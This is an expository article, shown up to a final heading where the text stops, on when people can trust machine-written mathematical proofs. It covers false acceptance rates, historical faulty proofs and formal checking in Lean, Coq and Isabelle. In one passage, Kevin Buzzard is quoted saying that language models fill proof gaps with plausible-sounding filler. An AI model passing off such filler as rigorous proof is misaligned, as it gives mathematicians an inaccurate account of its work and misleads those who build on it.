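# Human Trust in Machine-Generated Mathematical Proofs and the Role of Formal Proof Checking

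## Informal proofs, formal proofs and what it means to trust one

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from definitions and results that mathematicians already accept. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people read them. AI systems now also write proofs, faster than anyone can read them, and computer programs can check some of these proofs step by step. Researchers study when a person has good grounds to believe a machine-generated proof, and how much of a careful reader's work a checking program can do.

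Readers missed errors in proofs long before AI, and a school puzzle shows how. This version follows Su's *One Equals Zero!*, with the factoring spelled out. It starts from the assumption that two nonzero numbers, x and y, are equal.

1. x = y
2. x² = xy (multiply both sides by x)
3. x² − y² = xy − y² (subtract y² from both sides)
4. (x − y)(x + y) = y(x − y) (factor both sides)
5. x + y = y (divide both sides by x − y)
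6. 2y = y (replace x by y)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by y)

The mistake is on line 5, which divides both sides by x − y. Since x equals y, this is division by zero, which is undefined. If x and y are both 3, line 4 becomes 0 × 6 = 3 × 0, which is true, but line 5 becomes 6 = 3. The University of Calgary's *Dividing by zero!* reduces the argument to the claim that 1 times 0 equals 2 times 0, and therefore 1 equals 2.

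A quick reader accepts line 5 because it looks like cancelling the same bracket from both sides, which was harmless in hundreds of earlier exercises. Nothing on the line itself looks odd. To see the error, the reader has to remember from line 1 that x = y and notice that this makes the bracket, x − y, equal to zero. Line 7 cancels y in the same way, but that step is valid because y is not zero.

Anyone who sees that this puzzle concludes 2 = 1 knows there is an error somewhere, and The Math Doctors remark that the fun is in finding it. The conclusion of a new research theorem doesn't reveal errors in this way, because nobody knows beforehand whether it is true. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025), a number theorist who works with arguments that run to scores of pages, warns that a single wrong minus sign deep inside one of them can invalidate the main result. Even a true conclusion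 doesn't show that the steps are valid. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

### Informal and formal proof

The seven lines above are a bad informal proof. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps to the reader. Nearly every proof in a journal is informal, and a version with nothing left out would be unreadable. But what counts as routine depends on who is reading. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives an example, another one involving division by zero. An AI checker rejected a proof that inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix, because the stated conditions allowed some of those entries to be zero. The human expert had accepted the proof, on the unwritten understanding that in this field the entries are always positive. Either judgment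 is defensible, and they could differ only because the text didn't state that the entries are positive.

A formal proof leaves no such room, because its author writes it in a fixed logical language where every line is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. In such a language, the rule for cancelling includes a condition: from ac = bc one may conclude a = b if c is not zero, and the author must prove that c is not zero. At line 5, the author would have to prove that x − y is not zero when x = y. That cannot be done, so the derivation stops there, even if a tired or hurried reader would have missed the error.

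Writing proofs in this much detail by hand is tedious, so people use a proof assistant, software in which a person or an AI system writes formal proofs for a computer to check. Most of the recent AI-written mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean. As Kontorovich describes it, Lean accepts each line or indicates an error, and a small part of the program, the kernel, performs the final check.

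Plausibility is how correct an argument appears to someone who has not checked every step. The argument for 2 = 1 is highly plausible down to line 5. Mathematicians have to rely on plausibility because nobody checks every step of everything they use, and it has been a fair guide to whether human authors' proofs are correct. Overtrust is accepting arguments more often, or more confidently, than their correctness warrants. A single mistake is not enough to count as overtrust. If a referee is 90% confident in each of a hundred proofs and ten turn out to be wrong, the referee has judged them well, but if forty turn out to be wrong, the referee has overtrusted them. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false findings in AI-assisted science, uses nearly the same quantity, the gap between the hit rate an observer believes in and the actual hit rate.

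### Trusting the author, the argument or the procedure

A mathematician who says "I trust this theorem" may have any of three things in mind.

Readers often trust a proof because they trust its author. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. That is sensible as long as authors have something to lose. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has made Lean his career project, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler because a model, unlike a colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong. In an earlier remark that Kontorovich quotes, Buzzard distinguished a writer who believes the text is true from one that believes it is plausible. Whether a model believes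 anything is debatable, but the practical problem exists either way. In a human paper, readers can pick up hints of reliability from the exposition or the handling of awkward cases. These hints no longer separate good papers from bad ones when a single system produces a hundred a day in the same confident style.

A mathematician may instead trust a proof because they have followed the argument and found each step sound. Only this kind of trust brings understanding as well as belief. Checking a proof this way is slow, and the puzzle above shows how it can fail.

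The remaining basis for trust is the procedure that checked the proof, such as expert refereeing, a numerical test or a run through a proof assistant. These procedures differ a good deal in strength. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) arranges them on a "trust spectrum", with numerical and probabilistic checks at the soft end, computer algebra systems (programs that manipulate formulas by rule) in the middle and machine-checked proof at the hard end. Refereeing is an awkward case because a referee who goes easy on a famous mathematician is again trusting the author.

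With a formal proof, trust shifts almost entirely to procedure. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the trust rests on a checker that every user shares and that people have examined for years. The proof itself needs no review, so its author can be anonymous, dishonest or a machine. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) likewise concludes that when models write such proofs without supervision, nobody has to trust their reasoning. Someone still has to read the formal statement and check that it matches the intended informal theorem (statement fidelity), because the checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement.

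### The false acceptance rate

Any way of checking proofs, including human reading, will pass some wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that a reader or checker accepts as correct. The literature has no settled name for this error, and "false acceptance" is less ambiguous than the existing terms. *QED* (2026), which presents an AI system for proving open problems, calls accepting a wrong proof a false positive, while *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* calls it a false negative.

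The false acceptance rate means little without the share of correct proofs that the same reader accepts, because a reader who rejects every proof has a rate of zero. The strict AI checker that objected to the zero entries rejected all 10 wrong proofs in its test and accepted 8 of the 11 correct ones.

Competent readers can still accept flawed proofs at high rates. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a checker who has time for only part of a document, and gives the example of 40 claims, 2 of them false, of which the checker samples 5 at random. The chance that the sample misses both false claims works out to 76%. A referee who checks 5 of a proof's 40 steps at random, and judges those 5 correctly, would therefore still pass about three in four proofs with two bad steps.

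What a user of mathematics wants to know is something else again: given that the reader accepted this proof, how likely is it to be correct? Call the share of correct proofs among all submissions p, the share of correct proofs that the reader accepts β, and the false acceptance rate α. Then the chance r that an accepted proof is correct is

r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

The probability that an accepted submission is correct equals the share of all submissions that are both correct and accepted, divided by the share that are accepted. Aksu (2026) proves this in *Odds Law* as a lemma about checkers in general, by applying Bayes' rule directly.

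Suppose a reader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and is given 10,000 proofs. If 80% of them are correct, the reader accepts 7,600 of the 8,000 correct proofs and 400 of the 2,000 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only 20% are correct, the reader accepts 1,900 of the 2,000 correct proofs and 1,600 of the 8,000 wrong ones, so only about 54% of the accepted proofs are correct.

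| Share of submissions that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,405 | 20 | 99.8% |
| 80% | 7,600 | 400 | 95% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 1,600 | 54% |
| 5% | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |

The reader has the same skill and takes the same care in every row of the table. Only the supply of proofs changes, but the reader's acceptances go from almost certainly right to usually wrong. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong ranges from one in several hundred to four in five. People find this unintuitive because the 20% sounds like the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. *Phantom Evidence* identifies this mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that a false claim looks convincing with the chance that a convincing claim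 is false. The same effect occurs in AI-text detection. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI writes half of all essays, 95% of the essays the detector flags are AI-written, but if AI writes one in a hundred, only about 16% are.

A referee can also overtrust proofs in this way while still reading carefully. Suppose a referee trained where 80% of submissions were correct, and learned to expect that 95% of accepted papers would hold up. If that referee moves to a pool where only 20% of submissions are correct, the expectation is 41 percentage points too high.

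*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) provides an example of such a pool. Its test set is drawn from First Proof, a project that measures how well AI systems solve research-level problems and has mathematicians referee the attempts. Of the 16 AI-written proofs in the set, 3 were correct and 13 flawed, and the set already excludes one system whose proofs each contained many errors. If the invented reader judged these 16 proofs, about 52% of their acceptances would be right. Sixteen proofs is a small sample, and the proportion will differ for other systems and problems.

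The formula also shows how much a better checker helps. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by β/α, which is 4.75 for the invented reader. If α equals β, acceptance tells us nothing about whether the proof is correct. If α is zero, every accepted proof is correct, whatever the quality of the pool. Even an α of one in a thousand would raise the 54% in the table to 99.6%. Some evidence suggests that AI checkers can be strict. The one in *QED* accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. If most of the other 197 were wrong, the invented reader would have accepted nearly forty of them. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the checker's true share of errors among the proofs it accepts could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

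The calculation assumes that α stays fixed as the pool gets worse, which is probably too optimistic. Wrong proofs from a fluent writer may be harder to catch than the wrong proofs on which the referee learned. If α rises from 20% to 50% in the pool where one proof in five is correct, the chance that an accepted proof is correct falls from 54% to 32%. However, a forewarned referee may read more carefully, which would lower α. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

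Errors remain a problem even at the top of the table, because mathematical results build on one another. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and says he would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. With the invented reader as a filter, 99.8% of accepted papers would be correct. But if a theorem rests on 100 such papers and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 81%.

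These questions became practical in 2026. In July, Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found it. On 6 October, the company published more than 700 AI-written manuscripts. Clason and colleagues counted formal proofs for fewer than half of them, and judge that human refereeing cannot keep up with such a volume. *ProofStudio* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which is more than any human could digest, according to Hindustan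 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

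## Results that were believed before they were rigorously proved

Mathematicians relied on results with faulty proofs long before machines wrote proofs. Some of these results were true, so a later author could supply a better proof, but others were false, and work that relied on them could also be wrong. Accepting a faulty proof is a false acceptance even when the result is true.

### Archimedes and Euler

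In the third century BC, Archimedes found areas and volumes by imagining shapes on a balance. In modern notation, his method finds the area under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1 like this:

1. Cut the region under the curve into vertical slices of no thickness. Do the same with the triangle under the line y = x.
2. Treat the horizontal axis as a lever that turns about the point 0. The triangle's slice at x has height x and sits at distance x, so its turning effect is x².
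3. The curve's slice at x has height x². Move it to distance 1 on the other side of the pivot, and its turning effect is also x², so the two slices balance.
4. Every pair of slices balances, so the whole triangle balances the whole curved region, hung at distance 1.
5. The triangle has area 1/2 and its centre of mass lies at distance 2/3, which gives a turning effect of 1/3. The curved region therefore has area 1/3.

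The answer is correct, but line 4 adds up infinitely many slices that each have zero area, and Greek geometry had no rule for when that is valid. Archimedes knew this, and according to *On the history of nested intervals* (2015), he wrote to Eratosthenes, the librarian of Alexandria, that the mechanical method was for finding a conclusion and the method of exhaustion was for proving it. Exhaustion traps an area between sums that are too small and too large, and brings the two as close together as anyone likes. Archimedes put the exhaustion proofs in his formal treatises and left out the mechanical method, so his readers did not have to take it on trust.

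Leonhard Euler asked more of his readers. The problem was to find the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of the inverse squares. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021), in *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes*, trace it to Pietro Mengoli in 1650, and note that Jakob Bernoulli later failed to solve it and asked in print for help. Euler, in *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, presented an answer to the St Petersburg Academy on 5 December 1735. The shorter of his two derivations runs as follows, with modern symbols:

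1. The sine function has the series sin s = s − s³/6 + s⁵/120 − …
2. It equals zero at s = 0, ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on.
3. Divide by s. The function (sin s)/s = 1 − s²/6 + s⁴/120 − … equals 1 at s = 0, and equals zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on.
4. Write this function as a product with one factor for each pair of roots: (1 − s²/π²)(1 − s²/4π²)(1 − s²/9π²)… (the unjustified step)
5. Compare the s² terms in lines 3 and 4: 1/6 = 1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …
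6. Multiply by π²: π²/6 = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

Line 4 uses a rule about polynomials. If a polynomial equals 1 at s = 0, its roots determine it, provided that complex roots are included and repeated roots are counted each time they occur. Euler treated the sine series as a polynomial of infinite degree and applied the same rule, but the rule is false for infinite series. For example, multiplying (sin s)/s by e^(s²), which is never zero and equals 1 at s = 0, gives a function with the same roots and the same value at 0, but its series begins 1 + 5s²/6. Applying lines 4 to 6 to this function would give −5π²/6 for the sum of the inverse squares, which is impossible because every term in the sum is positive.

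Euler had other reasons to believe his answer. He had already computed the sum to many decimal places, and the digits agreed with π²/6. His method also reproduced Leibniz's earlier series for π, and Euler argued that this agreement should remove all doubt about the method. The digits were strong evidence for the answer, but the agreement with Leibniz was weaker evidence for the method, since a method that works in two cases can fail in the next.

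His contemporaries made the same distinction. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack report that Daniel Bernoulli did not doubt the result but had two concerns about the argument. According to *Euler and the Gammafunction* (2019), the main criticism was that Euler had not shown that the sine has no other roots. *Eulers Horizonte* (2025), a German study of his working methods, quotes a later verdict that Euler's step was "an outright fallacy" in strict logic, although analogy made it reasonable. The result soon had better support. Nicolaus Bernoulli offered a quite different argument in 1738, and Euler published another proof in 1743, as well as an argument for the sine product itself. Karl Weierstrass developed the general theory of such products in the nineteenth century, and *Series for even powers of Pi by generalization Euler's method* (2024) credits him with showing that Euler's procedure was right.

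### Infinitesimals and limits

Calculus as a whole was in a similar position. To find the rate of change of x², Newton's followers increased x by a tiny amount o and divided the change in x² by o:

((x + o)² − x²)/o = (2xo + o²)/o = 2x + o

Early users of calculus found the slope of x² by dividing its change by a small increment o, which gave 2x + o. They then dropped the o to get 2x. George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and bishop, attacked this in *The Analyst* in 1734. The division requires that o is not zero, but the last step treats it as zero. The puzzle that "proves" 2 = 1 also depends on dividing by zero. Berkeley mocked the vanishing increments as "ghosts of departed quantities", but he accepted that the answers were right and suggested that two errors were cancelling out.

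He was right about the argument, but mathematicians kept using calculus because it predicted the motions of planets and pendulums. A satisfactory answer came only in the nineteenth century, when Augustin-Louis Cauchy and then Weierstrass rebuilt the subject on limits. In the modern definition, f(h) has the limit L as h approaches 0 if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(h) lies within ε of L whenever 0 < |h| < δ. In the example, f(h) = 2x + h lies within ε of 2x whenever 0 < |h| < ε, so δ = ε works and the limit is 2x. The condition 0 < |h| excludes h = 0, so dividing by h is valid.

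The new definitions also exposed false beliefs. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), blame casual reasoning for a "plague of problems" in eighteenth-century analysis over when infinite series converge. Even Cauchy stated in 1821 that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel gave an exception, sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …, which equals x/2 for every x between −π and π but drops to 0 at π. Historians disagree about exactly what Cauchy meant, but the theorem as most readers understood it was false and needs a stronger assumption, uniform convergence.

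In the 1960s Abraham Robinson put infinitesimals on a rigorous footing by building a number system that contains infinitely small quantities. *Interpreting the infinitesimal mathematics of Leibniz and Euler* (2016) finds close counterparts in such systems for Euler's infinitesimal proofs of the sine product. On that reading, Euler's ideas were sound, though he lacked a rigorous foundation for them.

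### Accepted proofs that failed

Euler's readers could see the doubtful step. In other cases, a proof looked complete and experts accepted it for years.

The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough for any map on a plane if countries that share a border must differ in colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and took the smallest of them. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that country, coloured the rest with four colours (which is possible because the remaining map is smaller) and put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he freed a colour by starting at a red neighbour, following every chain of red and green countries connected to it, and exchanging red and green throughout, which keeps the colouring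 valid.

In his 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, Alfred Kempe freed a colour for an uncoloured country by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. One swap is enough when the uncoloured country has four neighbours. When it has five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, each valid on its own. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which the first swap changes the chain that the second depends on, so that making both leaves two adjacent countries the same colour. The error had gone unnoticed for eleven years, even though the problem was famous and the proof was short. Heawood also showed that Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough.

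The proof of Dehn's lemma took longer to repair. The lemma is roughly that if a loop on the edge of a three-dimensional space bounds a disc that may cut through itself away from the rim, the loop also bounds one that does not cut through itself. Max Dehn published a proof in 1910, Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957. Jaffe and Quinn count this as one of the less harmful failures, because by then topologists openly treated the lemma as an important conjecture.

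The damage was wider in the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which flourished in the decades around 1900 and relied heavily on geometric intuition to study curves and surfaces. Some of its claims were true but needed new proofs, and others were false. Francesco Severi, one of its leaders, claimed in 1946 that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are the simplest kind of singular point, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. Jaffe and Quinn write that the school collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation, and that in 1946 André Weil still felt obliged to defend his interest in the subject.

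Several mathematicians qualified that account in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah et al., 1994). The historian Jeremy Gray replied that the school's lack of rigour is a modern perception that came from Oscar Zariski, and that its members regarded key results as secure at one time and doubtful at another. Saunders Mac Lane credited the Italian intuitions with encouraging a long line of algebraists to develop rigorous methods. Even on this kinder view, outsiders could not reliably tell which results to use.

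Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two such errors of his own in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. One was in a key lemma of his 1992–93 paper on the foundations of motivic cohomology, which several groups studied in seminars and used. Nobody noticed it until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications.

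The other error was worse, because the theorem was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published it in 1991. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument that it could not be true, but did not find the mistake in their proof. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013. He explained that a hard technical argument by a trusted author is hardly ever checked in detail if it resembles arguments known to be correct. In this case, trust in the author and the plausibility of the argument misled even specialists who had good reason to care whether the theorem was true.

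He responded by working on proof assistants. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) quotes the mathematician André Joyal as saying the aim was that software would establish that a submitted proof is correct, and the referee would only have to decide whether the result is interesting.

Readers could not rely on an author's reputation either. Henri Poincaré announced in 1900 that a closed space with the same Betti numbers (which count certain kinds of hole) as the three-dimensional sphere must be that sphere. Morris Hirsch recounts in the *Responses* that Poincaré published a counterexample in 1904 and replaced the claim with what became the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in 2002–03. Gray adds that two distinguished judges, Weierstrass and Charles Hermite, missed a major mistake in Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics, and that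 Poincaré found it himself.

| Claim | Argument published | Error or gap exposed | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inverse squares add up to π²/6 | Euler, 1735 | Within a few years | Yes |
| A convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum | Cauchy, 1821 | Abel, 1826 | No, as usually read |
| Four colours are enough for every map | Kempe, 1879 | Heawood, 1890 | Yes, proved in 1976 |
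| A closed space with the sphere's Betti numbers is the sphere | Poincaré, 1900 | Poincaré, 1904 | No |
| Dehn's lemma | Dehn, 1910 | Kneser, 1929 | Yes, proved in 1957 |
| A surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes | Severi, 1946 | Later examples, with 65 nodes by 1996 | No |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1991 | Simpson, 1998 | No |

Readers also reject sound work. Hirsch twice saw a reliable mathematician doubt George Birkhoff's proof of a theorem that Poincaré had conjectured, try to correct it, and find that it had been correct. Lehalle writes that scholars dismissed the Chinese *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art* as incorrect mathematics for centuries, until researchers between 1960 and 1980 recognized its recipes as advanced algorithms.

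### Was intuition usually right?

Michael Atiyah, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, wrote that this history is full of "happy inspiration triumphing over a lack of rigour", and he named Euler and Srinivasa Ramanujan as examples. Jaffe and Quinn wanted more caution, but they granted that the insights in most of their examples from topology seemed to be correct. Such successes can make it seem that what a strong mathematician believes is probably true and that the proof is a formality.

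Judging mathematical intuition by such examples invites survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Textbooks teach Euler's sum because it is true, whereas a false belief from 1735 would get a footnote at most. Suppose mathematicians of some period held 100 unproved beliefs, 60 true and 40 false, and later generations remember half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones. They remember 30 true beliefs and 4 false ones, so intuition appears to have been right 88% of the time when it was right only 60% of the time.

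Ramanujan's record is less impressive once his errors are included, such as the wrong claims about the distribution of prime numbers in his early letters to G. H. Hardy. Numerical evidence can mislead too. Every table of primes showed fewer primes up to x than the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, predicts, and many mathematicians expected this to hold for all x. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often. Nobody has found a specific x where it does, although one exists below 10^317. Euler's decimals were stronger evidence, because a sum is far less likely to agree with π²/6 to many digits by accident than a pattern is to hold in every case checked so far.

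The list of famous intuitions contains too few false theorems, and the list of known errors may contain too many. Someone may eventually find a counterexample to a false theorem, which makes people look for the error in its proof. A true theorem has no counterexamples, so a faulty proof of one may sit in a journal unnoticed. Neither Atiyah nor Jaffe and Quinn had a sample that could show how often intuition is right. To get one, someone would have to choose a set of results before knowing how they turned out, such as every theorem in one year of a journal, and check them all.

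Even a good success rate for Euler or Poincaré would apply only to people like them, who tested their ideas and dropped many before publishing. It would be little help in judging a plausible argument from an author with no such record.

### Should mathematicians label speculation?

The exchange among Atiyah, Jaffe, Quinn and the others began with physics. By the early 1990s, physicists such as Edward Witten were using string theory and quantum field theory to predict striking theorems about knots and spaces, often without proofs. Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, proposed rules for handling such work. They welcomed speculation in mathematics but wanted authors to label it as speculation.

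Jaffe and Quinn compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences, because both are ways of correcting guesses. They proposed that an author without a complete proof write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and preferably flag the work as incomplete in its title. In their view, a major share of the credit should go to whoever later supplies the proof. They also wanted journals to stop publishing announcements of results before a journal had accepted the full proofs.

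They had two main reasons. The first was that mathematicians can build quickly on one another's papers because the refereed literature is unusually reliable, and even a small share of serious errors would force everyone to spend far more time checking. The second was that when a famous author claims a theorem but only sketches the proof, others get little credit for filling in the details and cannot safely build on the claim. Their examples included William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They said that Thurston had never fully published the proof and that the claim had become a roadblock for many researchers.

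Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), disagreed with that description and with the picture of mathematics behind it. He said that his proof had been complete, including the details, and had withstood a great deal of scrutiny. The difficulty was in communicating it. Topologists could follow parts of it in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin to understand the same parts. He had sent his notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars spent weeks on single passages. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) observes that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his own work in it.

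He argued more broadly that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, which a count of theorems does not measure. As evidence he described his earlier work on foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. He proved major theorems quickly and published at least the most important ones in respectable papers, and within a few years other researchers left the field. He thought his papers were too hard to learn from and that he had left too little for others to do. If he was right, the remedy Jaffe and Quinn proposed would not have helped, because these theorems already had published proofs.

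Thurston held that confidence in mathematical results comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas and talking to one another. He wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at detecting weak points. He cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Experts soon believed the proof because of its main ideas, long before they could check the details.

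Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was an unlucky example, because it had a serious gap. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), pointed out that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and concluded that written documents "really are primary". Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof in September 1994. The experts were right about the theorem and most of the strategy, as Thurston said, but for more than a year nobody could safely cite the theorem. Referees found the gap by reading the manuscript line by line.

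Gray saw that labels don't help when authors are unaware of their mistakes. As far as he knew, all the mathematicians in the cautionary tales had done their best to publish correct statements. They had no doubts to convey with a label, so Kempe and Dehn would have written "theorem" under any labelling rule.

Jaffe and Quinn also replied that few of their critics seemed to have suffered from the problem, and suggested that this was because a powerful mathematician at a major centre can tell which claims are solid. Most mathematicians cannot, and they depend on what is in print. Jaffe and Quinn seem to have been right about this, since Thurston's social process works best for people who can ask their colleagues in person.

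### The four-colour theorem and the surveyability objection

A dispute about computers had started earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by building on Kempe's approach. Kempe's argument had failed in one case, a country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that no smallest counterexample could contain any of these arrangements, so there is no counterexample.

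The computer part of Appel and Haken's proof took about 1,200 hours. The printed part ran to 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche, according to their own account, which Hirsch quotes. By 1981 one independent reader had checked about 40% of 400 key pages and corrected 15 errors, and in 1984 another reader found one more. Appel and Haken answered that they had repaired every error within two weeks and that such slips did not threaten the proof. Their answer is less reassuring about the pages nobody had checked.

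In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the Appel–Haken proof of the four-color theorem changes what the word "proof" means. He said that a traditional proof convinces a rational reader, can be formalized and is surveyable, which means that mathematicians can go through all of it and verify it. No person could survey the Appel–Haken proof. In his view, a well-designed computer experiment had filled a gap in the proof, so mathematicians' knowledge of the theorem rested partly on experiment, as knowledge in physics does.

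Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability depends on the reader and comes in degrees. A proof can be valid even if a student can't follow it. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, makes Tymoczko's boundary even harder to defend. People wrote that proof, and it runs to about 15,000 journal pages. Hirsch asked whether any expert claimed to have read it all. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the project, had declared the classification complete in 1983, but one large case had no published proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004. Mathematicians used the theorem during those two decades, even though its proof was incomplete and could not be surveyed.

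Tymoczko's comparison with experiment was sound in one respect, because computers do make mistakes. Oscar Lanford, who used a computer in one of his proofs, warned that an author must know whether the program is correct and also how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Hirsch reports that a colleague at Berkeley had found an error caused by the computer's time-sharing system. He also mentions a widely shared output from Maple, a computer algebra program, that, if correct, would have refuted the unique factorization of whole numbers into primes.

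Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with such doubts. He believed people wanted to understand why four colours are enough and couldn't learn this from the computer proof. But Tymoczko's objection was about knowledge, and a better explanation would not by itself answer it.

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, teach it, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, and they find errors along the way. The three were criticizing program verification, then a popular hope in computer science, which uses formal proofs to show that software meets its specification. They said that such proofs are long and dull, so nobody will read or discuss them, and the proofs will never earn the same confidence.

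In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis accurately described how mathematicians come to accept proofs by discussing and using them, but they overestimated how well this process catches errors. Colleagues discussed Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years before its error was found, and seminars used Voevodsky's flawed lemma for about six. They were also right that almost nobody reads long formal proofs. That matters only if a program can't check the proofs instead, and in 1979 no checker had yet handled a major research theorem.

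### Three results that went to a proof assistant

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to check it. In 2003, after about four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published a version of the proof in 2005.

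Nobody had found a fatal error, but peer review had failed because a dozen willing experts could not finish reading the proof in several years. In 2003, Hales began a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof, including its computations. He and colleagues published a list of corrections to the original proof in 2010. The team completed the formal proof in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one set of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

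The four-colour theorem had reached the same point sooner. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the Appel–Haken proof, gave up and wrote their own, which used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal version in the proof assistant Coq. It verified both the reasoning people had done by hand and the programs that checked the cases. Readers still could not survey every case, but instead of a special-purpose program that only its authors knew well, they now had to trust Coq, which many people used for other purposes, and the formal statement of the theorem, which is short enough to read. Tymoczko's objection still applies in a weaker form, since belief in the theorem depends on a physical machine.

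Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, asked for a machine check of his proof before anyone had found fault with it, whereas Hales had turned to a proof assistant after human refereeing ended. In December 2020 Scholze published a challenge on Kevin Buzzard's blog, inviting people to formalize a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen. The theorem supports a new foundation for parts of analysis, and he thought it might be his most important result. He was almost sure of the proof, but wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem so basic. Study groups around the world had worked through the surrounding theory, but as far as he knew, none had worked through this proof.

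Another reason he gave was that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for incorrect solutions in olympiad selection exams, and top mathematicians had once approved his proof of a major conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up.

A team led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge in Lean. By the end of May 2021 it had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and it finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof was correct apart from small errors that the team could repair. The work took about nineteen months, compared with eleven years for Flyspeck, partly because the team could use Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and checked theorems, which volunteers had built up by then.

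## How readers decide that a proof is correct

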